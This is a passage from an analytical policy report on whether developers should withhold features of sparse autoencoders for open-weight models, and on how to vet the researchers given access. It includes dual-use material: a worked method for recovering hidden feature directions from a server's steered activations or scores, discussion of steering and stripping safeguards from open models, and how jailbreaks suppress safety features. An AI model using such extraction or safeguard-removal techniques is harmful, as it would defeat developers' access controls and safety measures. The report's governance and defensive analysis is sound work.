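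| What it unlocks | Malware analysis, incident response, checking of vulnerabilities | Authorised attacks and the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure; research on the most severe techniques |
| Main evidence | Identity or business check; description of the work | Also accreditations, certified staff, public research or redacted test reports, depending on the applicant | Also proof of authority and a list of tasks the lower tier doesn't allow |
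| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand has caused delays | None |

An individual must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations must also attest to security measures, which are stricter in higher tiers. The measures for Red Team Access include background checks and control over the devices people use. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

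All three tiers still prohibit some activities, such as extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Approval changes only the cybersecurity filters, so a user approved to write exploits faces the usual limits on biology. Anthropic normally keeps participants' data to watch for misuse, and people review what its automated systems flag. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its discretion if it sees policy violations.

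Anthropic's application process is far more transparent than applying to Goodfire by email. A doctoral student can see which tier is open to individuals, what documents to prepare and how long a decision should take. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but only to Anthropic itself, and the company doesn't publish how many applications it approves.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI started earlier than Anthropic and opened its scheme to more people. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside the model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI aimed to give defenders more help while strengthening the basic safeguards for everyone else. In April it added tiers, giving users more capable tools if they completed more verification. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's approach, which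 at that point was to give access to about 40 chosen organisations.

OpenAI has individuals verify their identity online and companies apply on behalf of their teams. A company's answers and attestations become part of its contract, so a company that lied about its work would presumably be in breach. Verified users get fewer refusals, but OpenAI still blocks some requests. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* lists credential theft, malware deployment and unauthorized attacks on other people's systems as blocked.

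OpenAI is less able to monitor requests that come through another company's platform, because it sees less about who is asking and why. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI may therefore limit the use of its more permissive models by customers whose data it doesn't retain. Anthropic has a similar rule, so both companies ask users to give up some privacy in return for more capability.

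The top level is now called Daybreak Red. On 5 November, OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers in that programme. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), the model wrote working exploits for 948 Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI rated the model's hacking ability "Critical" under its own safety framework, one level above its rating for the previous cyber model. Daybreak Red customers also needed separate approval to use the model, according to TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber*.

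A successor, GPT-6.2 Cyber, followed within a month. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026) reported on 2 December that eligible customers could get early access, with no date yet for wider release. It also reported that customers of Amazon's cloud service get GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak Red and two general-purpose GPT-6 models through Daybreak Blue. New models arrive so quickly that a decision about who may use one can be out of date within weeks, but a provider that hosts its models can keep revising who has access.

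Selective access gives these companies a good deal of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that they now help decide which defenders get the strongest tools. Shevlane anticipated this concern and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. Shevlane also questioned whether open release spreads power as widely as people assume, since those who already have money and legal authority may gain most from a new tool. The US government's role in Anthropic's top tier is a step towards outside involvement, but it doesn't give applicants a way to appeal to an independent body.

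### Which controls survive when the weights are public

These programmes work because the model stays on the company's servers. Anyone Anthropic rejects can't get Mythos by downloading most of it and rebuilding the rest. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, set limits, spot unusual activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. The developer can't do any of these to a copy that someone has downloaded.

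The table compares a closed model with features that a developer has removed from an SAE for an open-weight model and keeps on its own server. The developer withholding those features is in a weaker position than the developer of a closed model, even if it never hands over a file containing them.

| Control | Closed model | Removed features of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Decides who can use the model | Decides who can use the developer's copy of the features |
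| Logging and limits | Cover everything people do with the model | Cover only requests to the server |
| Revocation | Ends use of the model | Ends use of the server; the user keeps the model |
| New safeguards | Reach every user at once | Don't reach models on users' computers |
| Control of modification | Users can retrain the model only if the provider allows it | None over the model |
| Control of reproduction | Strong, though people can train a rival on its answers | Weak, because anyone can train another SAE |

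If the developer sends approved researchers a file, as Goodfire's model cards suggest it does, the controls in the second, third and fourth rows fail as well. The developer can then rely only on vetting and whatever the researchers have agreed to. Guidance on outside access gives little help with this case. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (RUSI, 2026), from a British defence think tank, covers only closed models. It recommends time-limited access and a matrix for weighing each kind of access against its security risks.

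Open weights can also help a user copy features from a server. In the toy model from earlier, the activation was (2, 1.96, 2.28). Suppose an approved user asks the server to suppress a hidden feature with α = −3, and the server returns the steered activation, (2, 0.16, −0.12). The user can run the same prompt on their own copy of the model to get the original activation. Subtracting the original from the steered activation gives (0, −1.8, −2.4), and dividing by −3 gives the hidden direction, (0, 0.6, 0.8), after a single request to the server.

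A server that returned only feature scores would leak more slowly. For any token on which the feature is active, its score is

z = w · h + b

where w is the feature's row in the encoder, h is the activation and b is the offset. For Qwen3-8B, w has 4,096 entries, so there are 4,097 unknowns including b. The user can compute every h at home. Exact scores for 4,097 suitably varied tokens would therefore be enough to solve for the whole row, which the user could then use to detect the concept without the server. For a closed model the same attack fails unless the provider also reveals the activations, because the user doesn't know h.

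A server could block both methods by returning only text, but researchers would then lose the activations that much interpretability work depends on. As a compromise, Shevlane suggests that researchers upload their analysis to the developer, who runs it and returns only the results. This would suit a filtered SAE particularly well, because researchers could write and debug their code on the public version, then send it to the developer to run on the complete set of features. Someone would still need to check that the results didn't contain the hidden directions.

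## Does restricting the tools matter once the model weights are public?

Filtering a published SAE doesn't change the model, which anyone can still download. Restricting the tool therefore prevents harm only if the withheld part would let people do more damage than they already can with the weights and everything else available. The difference is probably small for most of what Goodfire removed, but it may be larger for private data, specialist models and tools that took enormous computing power to make.

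### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) propose a six-step framework for assessing it. An assessor identifies the threat and who is likely to carry it out, then describes the risk and the defences that exist without open models. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states any assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

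They also found considerable marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people, because users could adapt open image models to a particular person and had already done so. They found low marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws, partly because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the models too. AI has since become far better at finding flaws, as Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed, so the low-risk judgement needs revisiting.

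Developers now use marginal risk in release decisions. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI judged the marginal risk of its gpt-oss models to be small, partly by comparing them with existing open models. But it warned that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of capability without any single large jump. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raises the same problem. If ten successive releases each raise the risk by 5%, total risk rises by 63%.

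Most evaluations still fail to compare models systematically with existing alternatives, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI.

For an interpretability tool, those alternatives include the model's weights, the filtered version of the tool and every other method that works on the same model. A misuser will normally take the easiest route. Suppose that steering a model takes one hour with the full SAE and two hours with another method, while rebuilding the SAE takes 30 hours. Withholding the SAE adds only one hour, because the misuser can use the other method instead of rebuilding the SAE. If the other method takes only half an hour, withholding the SAE makes no difference.

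### Disturbing and private text

Goodfire mostly worried about graphic descriptions of crimes. Restricting the tools can work well against accidental exposure to them, even when the weights are public. Someone browsing a list of features who doesn't want to stumble on a detailed account of a murder won't train a new SAE to find one.

The harm comes from a feature's labels and example texts. A developer can hide these behind a warning and leave the feature's direction in the file. Deleting the direction too would not protect readers any further, and it would take a working feature away from researchers. Hiding the text protects readers only on the developer's own pages, because others can produce new labels and examples, as Neuronpedia has for Goodfire's SAE.

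Example texts can also expose private information, such as a name or a medical problem that someone typed into a chatbot. The marginal risk depends on where the text came from. Goodfire's chat logs were already public, so quoting them reveals little, although a searchable list of features could make an embarrassing passage easier to find. But the Qwen team trained its SAEs on in-house data, according to *Qwen-Scope*, and a passage from that data could be new to outsiders. A developer can avoid this problem by taking its example texts from a public dataset.

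It is less clear whether the SAE's weights could reveal training text. A feature's direction contains no text and reflects many passages. McGrath and colleagues suggested that their SAE might have memorised material that appears in every chat, such as the model's knowledge cutoff date. That material is harmless, but the genomic attacks showed that summary statistics can expose individuals.

*Qwen-Scope* reports no test for this kind of leak. A developer could train one SAE on data that includes invented personal messages and another on the same data without them, then check whether an attacker could tell which was which. If the attacker succeeded, the developer would have good reason to withhold the weights of an SAE trained on private data, because outsiders couldn't recreate the leak by training on different text. The developer would also need to test the underlying model, which may have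 learned from the same private data.

### What it costs to remake a withheld SAE

Someone who wants a missing feature can train another SAE. Take a model with 9 billion parameters, activations of 4,096 numbers and an SAE with 65,536 features. The Qwen team's SAEs for Qwen3.5-9B have these dimensions. Each feature needs a row in the encoder and a direction in the decoder, so the SAE has

2 × 4,096 × 65,536 ≈ 537 million parameters

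plus about 70,000 offsets. Suppose that the training data contains 200 million tokens. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition. Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. The total is therefore:

- Running the model: 2 × (9 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁸) = 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations
- Training the SAE: 6 × (5.37 × 10⁸) × (2 × 10⁸) ≈ 0.6 × 10¹⁸ operations
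- Both together: about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

An accelerator, the kind of chip AI companies use for training, would finish in about three hours at a sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. About 85% of that time would be spent running the model to collect activations, so doubling the number of features would add only about 15% to the total time.

This estimate covers one layer and one pass through the data. It assumes that the first attempt works and that the chip never waits for data. Two published SAEs suggest it is optimistic: *Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18*, by the Hugging Face user caiovicentino1, and *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026), by the company Kroonen AI. The table applies the same formula to both.

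| | Example above | Qwen3.5-4B SAE | Kroonen AI's SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model parameters | 9 billion | 4 billion | 9 billion |
| Activation width | 4,096 | 2,560 | 4,096 |
| Features | 65,536 | 40,960 | 16,384 |
| Training tokens | 200 million | 200 million | 50 million |
| SAE parameters | 537 million | 210 million | 134 million |
| Operations | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Time by the formula | 3 hours | 1.3 hours | 40 minutes |
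| Time the maker gives | – | About 9 hours | About 4 hours |

The makers used a workstation card and a gaming card. Both averaged about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second, roughly a seventh of the speed assumed above. At that speed, the example would take about 20 hours. Kapoor and colleagues quote a rental price of $1.80 an hour for a data-centre chip in early 2024, and 20 hours at that price would cost $36.

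Labelling 65,536 features would add about $57, at the rate EleutherAI estimated for an open model. More careful labels are expensive. *Safe-SAIL* (Weng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the cost of detailed explanations as prohibitive and presents a method that reduces it by 55%.

The computing is therefore cheap, but the work takes some skill. The maker of the Qwen3.5-4B SAE had to write a training script because the standard software didn't support the model's design. Anyone repeating the work can now use that script.

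The cheap version would also be worse than a large developer's SAE. Google's original Gemma Scope used 8 billion tokens for its 9-billion-parameter model, 40 times as many as in this example. The Qwen3.5-4B SAE captured about 87% of the variation in the model's activations. Its maker trained a similar SAE for a Gemma model on a billion tokens, and that one captured 94%. The maker estimates that a billion-token run for Qwen3.5-4B would take 36 hours.

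A new SAE wouldn't exactly reproduce the withheld one. Paulo and Belrose, cited in *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026), found that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. But someone who wants to steer a model doesn't need an exact copy of a feature, because they can use any direction that produces the behaviour.

Remaking a full suite would be much harder. Gemma Scope 2 has more than a trillion parameters, about 1,900 times as many as the SAE in the example. If Google DeepMind trained all of them on 8 billion tokens, as in the original Gemma Scope, the training took about 4.8 × 10²² operations, not counting the computation needed to run Gemma. That would take the fast accelerator almost four years. Few outsiders could afford this, but few misusers would want the full suite, because someone who wants to change one behaviour in one model can usually manage with a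 single layer. A researcher comparing how a concept develops across layers and model sizes needs the whole suite.

Often there's no need to train anything. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the two models covered by Goodfire's SAEs, also has Arditi and Chen's SAEs and a separate collection called Llama Scope. Llama 3.3 70B has Anthropic's NLA. Weng and colleagues have published explanations for 1,758 features related to pornography, politics, violence and terror, which they intend for safety research. Those topics overlap heavily with the kinds of content Goodfire removed.

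### Easier ways to steer a model

SAEs may not be the best way to steer a model in the first place. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared them with several other methods on two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to make the model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answer to an unrelated request. A language model then scored the answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept (c), followed the instruction (i) and read as fluent text (f). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

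3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method can't score well by producing gibberish that mentions the concept.

Prompting the model to include the concept worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than both, and also worse than subtracting average activations, the simple alternative described at the start of this report. A new method from Wu and colleagues, which learns a single direction from labelled examples, came close to prompting and fine-tuning.

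These alternatives are cheap. Wu and colleagues had a language model write the 144 examples they used for each concept, at less than $0.00006 per example, or less than a cent per concept. They also published SAE-sized dictionaries of directions for the Gemma models.

Jørgensen and Hansen argue that *AxBench* was unfair to SAEs because it relied on Neuronpedia's automatic labels. A feature wrongly labelled "baseball" will fail the test even if it steers the model well. They relabelled features by matching them with tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several forums, the SAEs then came close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, but prompting still did better. The new test somewhat favours SAEs, because it includes only the 50 best matches between features and tags.

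If they're right, good labels are more useful than *AxBench* suggested, so a developer who keeps them private withholds more. But the work also shows that the labels are easy to replace. For most forums, the whole experiment took less than 24 hours on one server with H100 chips. Jørgensen and Hansen consider the extra risk from their method insignificant compared with that of ordinary fine-tuning.

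*AxBench* tested harmless concepts. A model trained to refuse dangerous requests won't cooperate with every prompt, so prompting's advantage may not extend to forbidden content. However, people often remove the safeguards on open-weight models by other means. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that thousands of text models have already been modified for this purpose. An unfiltered SAE therefore gives someone who wants to misuse a model one more option besides several that already work.

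Steering is also poor at making a model more competent. The Qwen team tried to use it to produce better answers for training, but found it insufficient for tasks that needed precise reasoning in several steps. Inducing bad behaviour, such as endless repetition, was easier. When the maker of the Qwen3.5-4B SAE amplified five features linked to reasoning language, the model's score on 50 maths questions fell by 8 percentage points. Every steering method caused the model to get some questions wrong that it would otherwise have got right.

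This makes steering better suited to producing crude or offensive text than accurate technical instructions. McGrath's pirate experiment supports this, since the model became less factually accurate as the steering became stronger. The harms that a withheld feature would most easily cause are therefore mostly the less serious ones.

### Specialist models may be different

Most of this evidence concerns chatbots. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting is hard to beat in *AxBench* partly because developers train chatbots to follow instructions. A biological model that works with DNA or protein sequences may not be able to process written requests, so a tool that shows where the model represents a particular property could add much more than it would for a chatbot.

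Labels for such a model may also be harder to replace. A language model can identify what ten passages about cooking have in common, but it might not recognise the property shared by ten protein sequences. Someone remaking the labels might need an expert or a good database. Jørgensen and Hansen's method works with labelled data of any kind, so this barrier could be low where suitable databases exist.

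An interpretability tool can't find knowledge that the model never learned. Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data has greatly reduced language models' knowledge of biological risks. Filtering seems to work for whole fields of science but less well for narrow topics, and one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. If a developer tries to suppress the knowledge after training, some of it may remain in the weights, and an interpretability tool might help someone find it. These results come from language models, so they are only indirect evidence about specialist biological models.

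Goodfire's view that open models were too weak for SAEs to affect biological risk is still reasonable for Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights haven't changed. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts open-weight models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a developer making an SAE for a new model can't rely on a judgement from 2024. If the new model is dangerous enough that its SAE needs protection, the developer should first ask whether to publish the weights.

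### The case for restricting anyway

Not everyone will remake a missing tool, even when computing costs are low. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into four groups by skill and resources. Ordinary users rely on ready-made software, while skilled developers can use public code on a single machine. Training a small SAE is realistic for skilled developers and the two better-resourced groups. Ordinary users would benefit much more from an unfiltered SAE with searchable labels, because they could type in a phrase and start steering within minutes.

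Small obstacles can deter casual misusers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing a model from hosting platforms creates a significant barrier for many of them, even though determined misusers can still find copies. Withholding a set of labelled features might have a similar effect.

The barrier lasts only until someone more skilled shares a replacement. Tse and colleagues describe this problem for open-weight models, where one capable team can publish a modified version that ordinary users then download. Steering vectors are even easier to share, since one with 4,096 numbers takes up about 8 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. One person can make a restriction fail for everyone, as with the leak of Meta's LLaMA weights.

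A delay still has some value. If publishing a feature would cause h extra incidents a month and a replacement appears after t months, withholding it prevents at most h × t incidents. For a popular chatbot, t could be a few weeks. For an obscure specialist model, nobody may ever make a replacement, so the restriction could stay effective for years.

Developers have a better argument for withholding SAEs trained on very large datasets. Suppose a rare and dangerous topic appears once in every million tokens. It would appear about 200 times in a dataset of 200 million tokens and 8,000 times in one of 8 billion, so an SAE trained on the larger dataset is more likely to learn a clear feature for it. A large developer could therefore find features that a hobbyist's SAE would miss. But a misuser who already knows the topic can collect examples and look for its direction without an SAE, so withholding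 features matters most when they would reveal something the misuser wouldn't have thought to look for.

Searching for features by label can also be unreliable. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a defence that ignores the written descriptions when choosing features, because current labelling methods are limited. An ordinary user searching by phrase would face the same problem without the expertise to get around it.

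### What filtering costs defenders

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against its risks. Much of the benefit of interpretability tools goes to people trying to make models safer, who often need the features that a filter would remove.

The Qwen team's toxicity classifier is a good example. For each of 13 languages, the team took 2,000 toxic and 2,000 clean texts and recorded which features became active. It then calculated, for every feature,

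Δ = (share of toxic texts on which it is active) − (share of clean texts on which it is active)

and kept the few features with the largest Δ. The classifier marks a new text as toxic if any of them becomes active. On English, it achieved an F1 score above 0.90. F1 combines the share of toxic texts that a classifier catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A classifier that caught 450 of 500 toxic texts and wrongly flagged 50 clean ones would score exactly 0.90.

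The classifier needs only a handful of features, so a filter could disable it completely. The features found in English worked fairly well in Russian and French, but much less well in Amharic. Features found with a tenth of the texts still gave about 99% of the original performance. That helps small safety teams, but it also makes it easy for misusers to search without labels.

Defenders also have alternatives. In *AxBench*, simpler methods that also use the model's activations beat SAEs at detecting concepts. A team that lost access to SAE features for toxicity could build a classifier another way, so the loss would be inconvenient but not disastrous.

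Features are harder to replace when defenders need a broad list of them. The Qwen team used its SAE to find gaps in the training data that teaches a model when to refuse. A language model picked out the safety-relevant features by their labels. The team then found which of these features the existing data never activated, generated new examples from their labels, and kept only the examples that activated the intended feature. With an SAE that lacked harmful features, the team would have missed many of these gaps.

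The team then trained Qwen3-8B on different mixtures of data. In the table, an attack succeeds when the model complies with a harmful prompt, and safety accuracy is 100% minus the average of the two error rates.

| Safety training data | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Safety accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing examples | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing and 4,000 untargeted synthetic examples | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
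| 4,000 existing and 4,000 feature-targeted examples | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing examples | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

With feature-targeted examples, safety accuracy rose from 71.75% to 77.75%, almost as high as with 15 times as much ordinary data. All of the improvement came from a drop of 14 percentage points in the share of harmless requests the model refused, while it became slightly worse at resisting attacks. The drop is useful, because a model that refuses a third of harmless requests is frustrating to use, but it doesn't show that the features made the model harder to misuse.

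The Qwen team also didn't repeat the experiment with a filtered SAE. The result suggests what defenders could lose, but they might lose less if the remaining features covered some of the same gaps.

Other defences depend on similar features. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* reports that jailbreaks often work by suppressing features that a plain harmful request would activate. A filter that deleted every feature connected with harmful requests could therefore remove some signals that reveal a jailbreak. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) describes features that made a model's answers up to 32% less toxic when amplified and more toxic when suppressed.

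Filtering probably hurts defenders more than attackers in cases like these. An attacker needs only one direction that works, and can often get it from a substitute, while a defender looking for gaps needs to see as many harmful concepts as possible and may not notice that some are missing. Approved access can reduce this disadvantage, but only if researchers know that the filtered features exist and the developer answers their requests.

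### When restriction is worthwhile

Restricting the tools is most likely to work before the weights are public. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, according to Tse and colleagues. Selected security partners tested it first, then more people got access through Z.AI's service, and the company published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The early stages of such a release would give a developer time to test an unfiltered SAE. Once the weights are out, the developer needs a specific reason to keep withholding features, such as private training data or a specialist model that outsiders would struggle to analyse.

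To find out whether a particular SAE creates marginal risk, a developer could run a controlled trial on its own computers. Every participant would get the same open-weight model and the same harmless stand-in for a dangerous task. OpenAI took a similar approach with gpt-oss, testing mainly harmless tasks that involve the most difficult steps. The developer would randomly assign participants to one of four groups:

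- the model alone
- the model and the filtered SAE
- the model and the unfiltered SAE
- the model and the best available substitute

The developer would record how many people in each group succeeded, how long they took and how much experience they had. The most important comparison is between the group given the unfiltered SAE and whichever other group did best. Comparing the SAE group only with the group given the model alone would exaggerate the risk, because real misusers could use the substitutes.

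Such a trial needs to be fairly large. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in two groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% at the usual 5% significance level, the developer would need about 196 people in each of four groups, or nearly 800 in total. It could run a cheaper first test with AI agents, though their results might not show how much the tool would help an inexperienced person.

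The benefit to defenders needs an equivalent test. The developer could rebuild the toxicity classifier and repeat the safety training with the filtered and unfiltered SAEs, then measure how much the filter reduces performance. If the unfiltered SAE gives misusers little advantage over the best substitute but clearly helps defenders, the developer should publish it and put a warning over the disturbing text. If it gives inexperienced people a large advantage on a dangerous task, the developer has good reason to withhold those features, and should repeat the trial when better substitutes appear.

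## Who should be approved, and how should they be checked?

A developer that has good reason to withhold features must still decide which researchers can have them. It can check an applicant's identity and competence, whether their purpose is acceptable, and whether an institution will take responsibility for them. Checking one of these well may reveal nothing about the others.

### Four questions and the checks that answer them

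| Question | Best check | How a hostile applicant can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Is this person who they claim to be? | An identity document, or a login from an employer | Apply under their real name |
| Are they competent? | References and earlier work | Be good at the job |
| Is the purpose acceptable? | Project review by someone who knows the field | Describe one project and carry out another |
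| Will an institution answer for them? | An agreement signed by the employer | Get a job at a respectable institution |

Enforcement depends on knowing who users are, because a ban has little effect on someone who can return under another name. Photo ID, which Anthropic requires from individuals in its cybersecurity programme, is good evidence of identity but shows little about what someone will do, since a person planning their first misuse has no record to find.

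References and publications show whether an applicant can do the work, so a skilled attacker will do well on them. They screen out novices, who gain most from a ready-made tool, but also students. It is more useful to ask whether the applicant can store the file safely, which a developer can judge from the applicant's description of where they will keep it and who else can open it.

Project review needs a written list of acceptable uses. For a filtered SAE, the reviewer can ask which of the removed features the project needs and why the public file isn't enough. A team building a classifier for violent text might need 40 features, and the developer could send only those. Project review works best for honest applicants whose plans are careless or too broad.

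A signed agreement adds little information about the applicant, except that an employer was willing to sign. It is useful if the researcher later breaks the terms, because the employer can discipline the researcher and the developer can sue the employer or refuse its next request. This doesn't work for an applicant with no employer, and it works badly if the employer is somewhere the developer can't realistically sue.

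### How many hostile applicants get through

Suppose 1,000 honest people and five hostile ones apply for access. The check rejects 80% of the hostile applicants and 10% of the honest ones.

| | Applied | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Hostile | 5 | 1 | 4 |

The check rejects 100 honest people and still admits one hostile person. About 96% of the people it rejects are honest, because so few applicants were hostile. These error rates are invented, and real ones would be hard to measure because a reviewer rarely learns that a rejected applicant was honest, or that an approved one was hostile but careful.

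If the tool is hosted, the result is fairly good. The provider has one hostile user instead of five, and can cut that person off if it notices the misuse. If approved users get a file, one hostile recipient can post it online, where the four rejected applicants can download it along with everyone else. If each hostile applicant independently has a 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one gets the file is

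1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

The check would need to stop about 99% of hostile applicants to have a 95% chance of keeping out all five. Even then, one of the 900 honest recipients might leak the file by accident.

A developer could add a second check with the same error rates. If the two were independent, the expected number of hostile users would fall from 1 to 0.2, while the number of honest people rejected would rise from 100 to 190. In practice the gain would probably be smaller, because a hostile applicant with a real university post and a plausible proposal is likely to pass both checks.

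Whether vetting is worthwhile also depends on the stakes. Let H be the harm one hostile user would do with the hosted tool, and B the benefit lost when an honest researcher can't use it. The single check prevents 4H of harm but loses 100B of benefit, so it is worthwhile only if H is more than 25 times B, even before counting the reviewers' time. For a model that can write working exploits, H could easily be that large. For most of the features Goodfire removed, H is probably tiny, because those features add so little risk.

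### One check for many datasets

Strict vetting is hard to justify for low-risk material, and genomics has a lighter alternative. *Registered access* (Dyke, Linden and colleagues, 2018) sets out a policy proposed by the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which develops standards for sharing genetic and health data. Under this policy, a system electronically verifies the user's identity and role, such as researcher or doctor. The user then agrees to a standard set of rules, a step called attestation. Users would ideally register and attest only once, but the system would authenticate them again before authorising each request (GA4GH, *A new access tier for genomic and health related data*).

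Registered access verifies users' identities well, but nobody reviews their projects, so it relies on their promise about how they will use the tools. It is still stricter than Neuronpedia's login, which confirms a user's email address but not their role.

GA4GH also has a standard, approved in December 2019, that lets several data holders share the results of a check. The *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions* (2021) defines a passport as a machine-readable digital identity that carries "visas", which record a researcher's roles and permissions. For example, a university could issue a visa confirming that a professor works there, and a data access committee could issue another confirming that it has approved her for a dataset. When she requests the data, the host's software uses her visas to determine whether to grant access.

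A similar passport could spare interpretability researchers from repeated checks. Suppose four developers each offer a restricted tool and run independent checks with the error rates above. An honest researcher who needs all four tools has a 66% chance of passing every check (0.9⁴), compared with 90% for one shared check. A hostile applicant who needs any one of the tools has a 59% chance of passing at least one of the separate checks (1 − 0.8⁴), compared with 20% for the shared check.

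Sharing also makes each mistake more serious, because one wrong decision can give a hostile person all four tools or deny an honest person all of them. A visa can go out of date too, for instance if a researcher leaves the university that vouched for her. Developers could reduce these problems by accepting a shared visa as proof of identity and employment while still reviewing projects themselves.

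Software could also do some of that review. *When Data Stays Locked*, in the International Journal of Population Data Science, describes a proposal for data holders to write their access conditions in a standard machine-readable form. A broker service would then check a researcher against several holders' conditions at once, and the holders would still decide who gets access. This would suit a clear rule such as "university staff only", but a person would still have to judge whether a red-teaming proposal is sincere.

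### Vetting under the EU's Digital Services Act

In the schemes above, whoever holds the data can decide how to vet people, or stop sharing altogether. Social media researchers have already lost access this way. Twitter (now X) withdrew its free research interface for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access to Research Online Harms*).

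The EU's Digital Services Act gives the decision to public authorities instead. Under Article 40(4), approved researchers can obtain non-public data from online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from Ireland's media regulator, lists seven criteria. Each researcher must:

- belong to a research organisation
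- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose who funds the research
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- show that the data and the period of access are necessary and proportionate
- study systemic risks in the EU, such as threats to elections, or the measures taken against them
- commit to publishing the results free of charge

These criteria cover the project and the institution in detail. Applicants have to show competence only in data security, and they don't need a publication record. The rules on funding and commercial independence concern whose interests the applicant serves, which would also matter if a competitor asked for a developer's unfiltered SAE.

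Each EU country has a Digital Services Coordinator, an independent authority that assesses applications. Researchers in the EU can apply to their own country's coordinator, which gives a preliminary opinion, or to the coordinator in the country where the platform is established, which always makes the final decision. In September 2025 Ireland's coordinator, Coimisiún na Meán, was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, because many technology companies have their European base in Ireland.

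The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) gives the deciding coordinator 80 working days, about 16 weeks, to send the platform a formal request for the data or tell the researcher why it can't. The coordinator may take longer if it explains the delay. It also decides how the researcher will get the data, and for sensitive material it can require hosted access with individual logins and records of use.

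A platform can object that it doesn't have the data or that sharing it would create a significant vulnerability. Commercial concerns may lead to tighter security but don't automatically justify refusal. If the coordinator rejects the objection, the platform can ask for mediation at its own expense, although the coordinator doesn't have to take part. Researchers can't ask for mediation.

The system has started slowly. Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025) found that 103 researchers planned to apply within a year and expected to submit 448 applications in the first six months. Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, almost seven months after applications opened, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had still not approved any by mid-September, according to a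 conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, which Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*.

The low number of applications doesn't prove that the rules put people off. Only 16% of the survey's respondents had full funding for their plans, and some researchers may have been waiting for guidance, which Coimisiún na Meán didn't publish until February 2026. It is more worrying that no application had been approved after more than ten months, even though the evidence for this is one blogger's notes on a talk.

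Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own rejected application in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on paid political content, partly because of its apparent role in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received the decision on 19 February 2026. They had failed five of the seven criteria. The Irish regulator rejected their proof that they worked at universities because it doesn't accept documents in the language they used.

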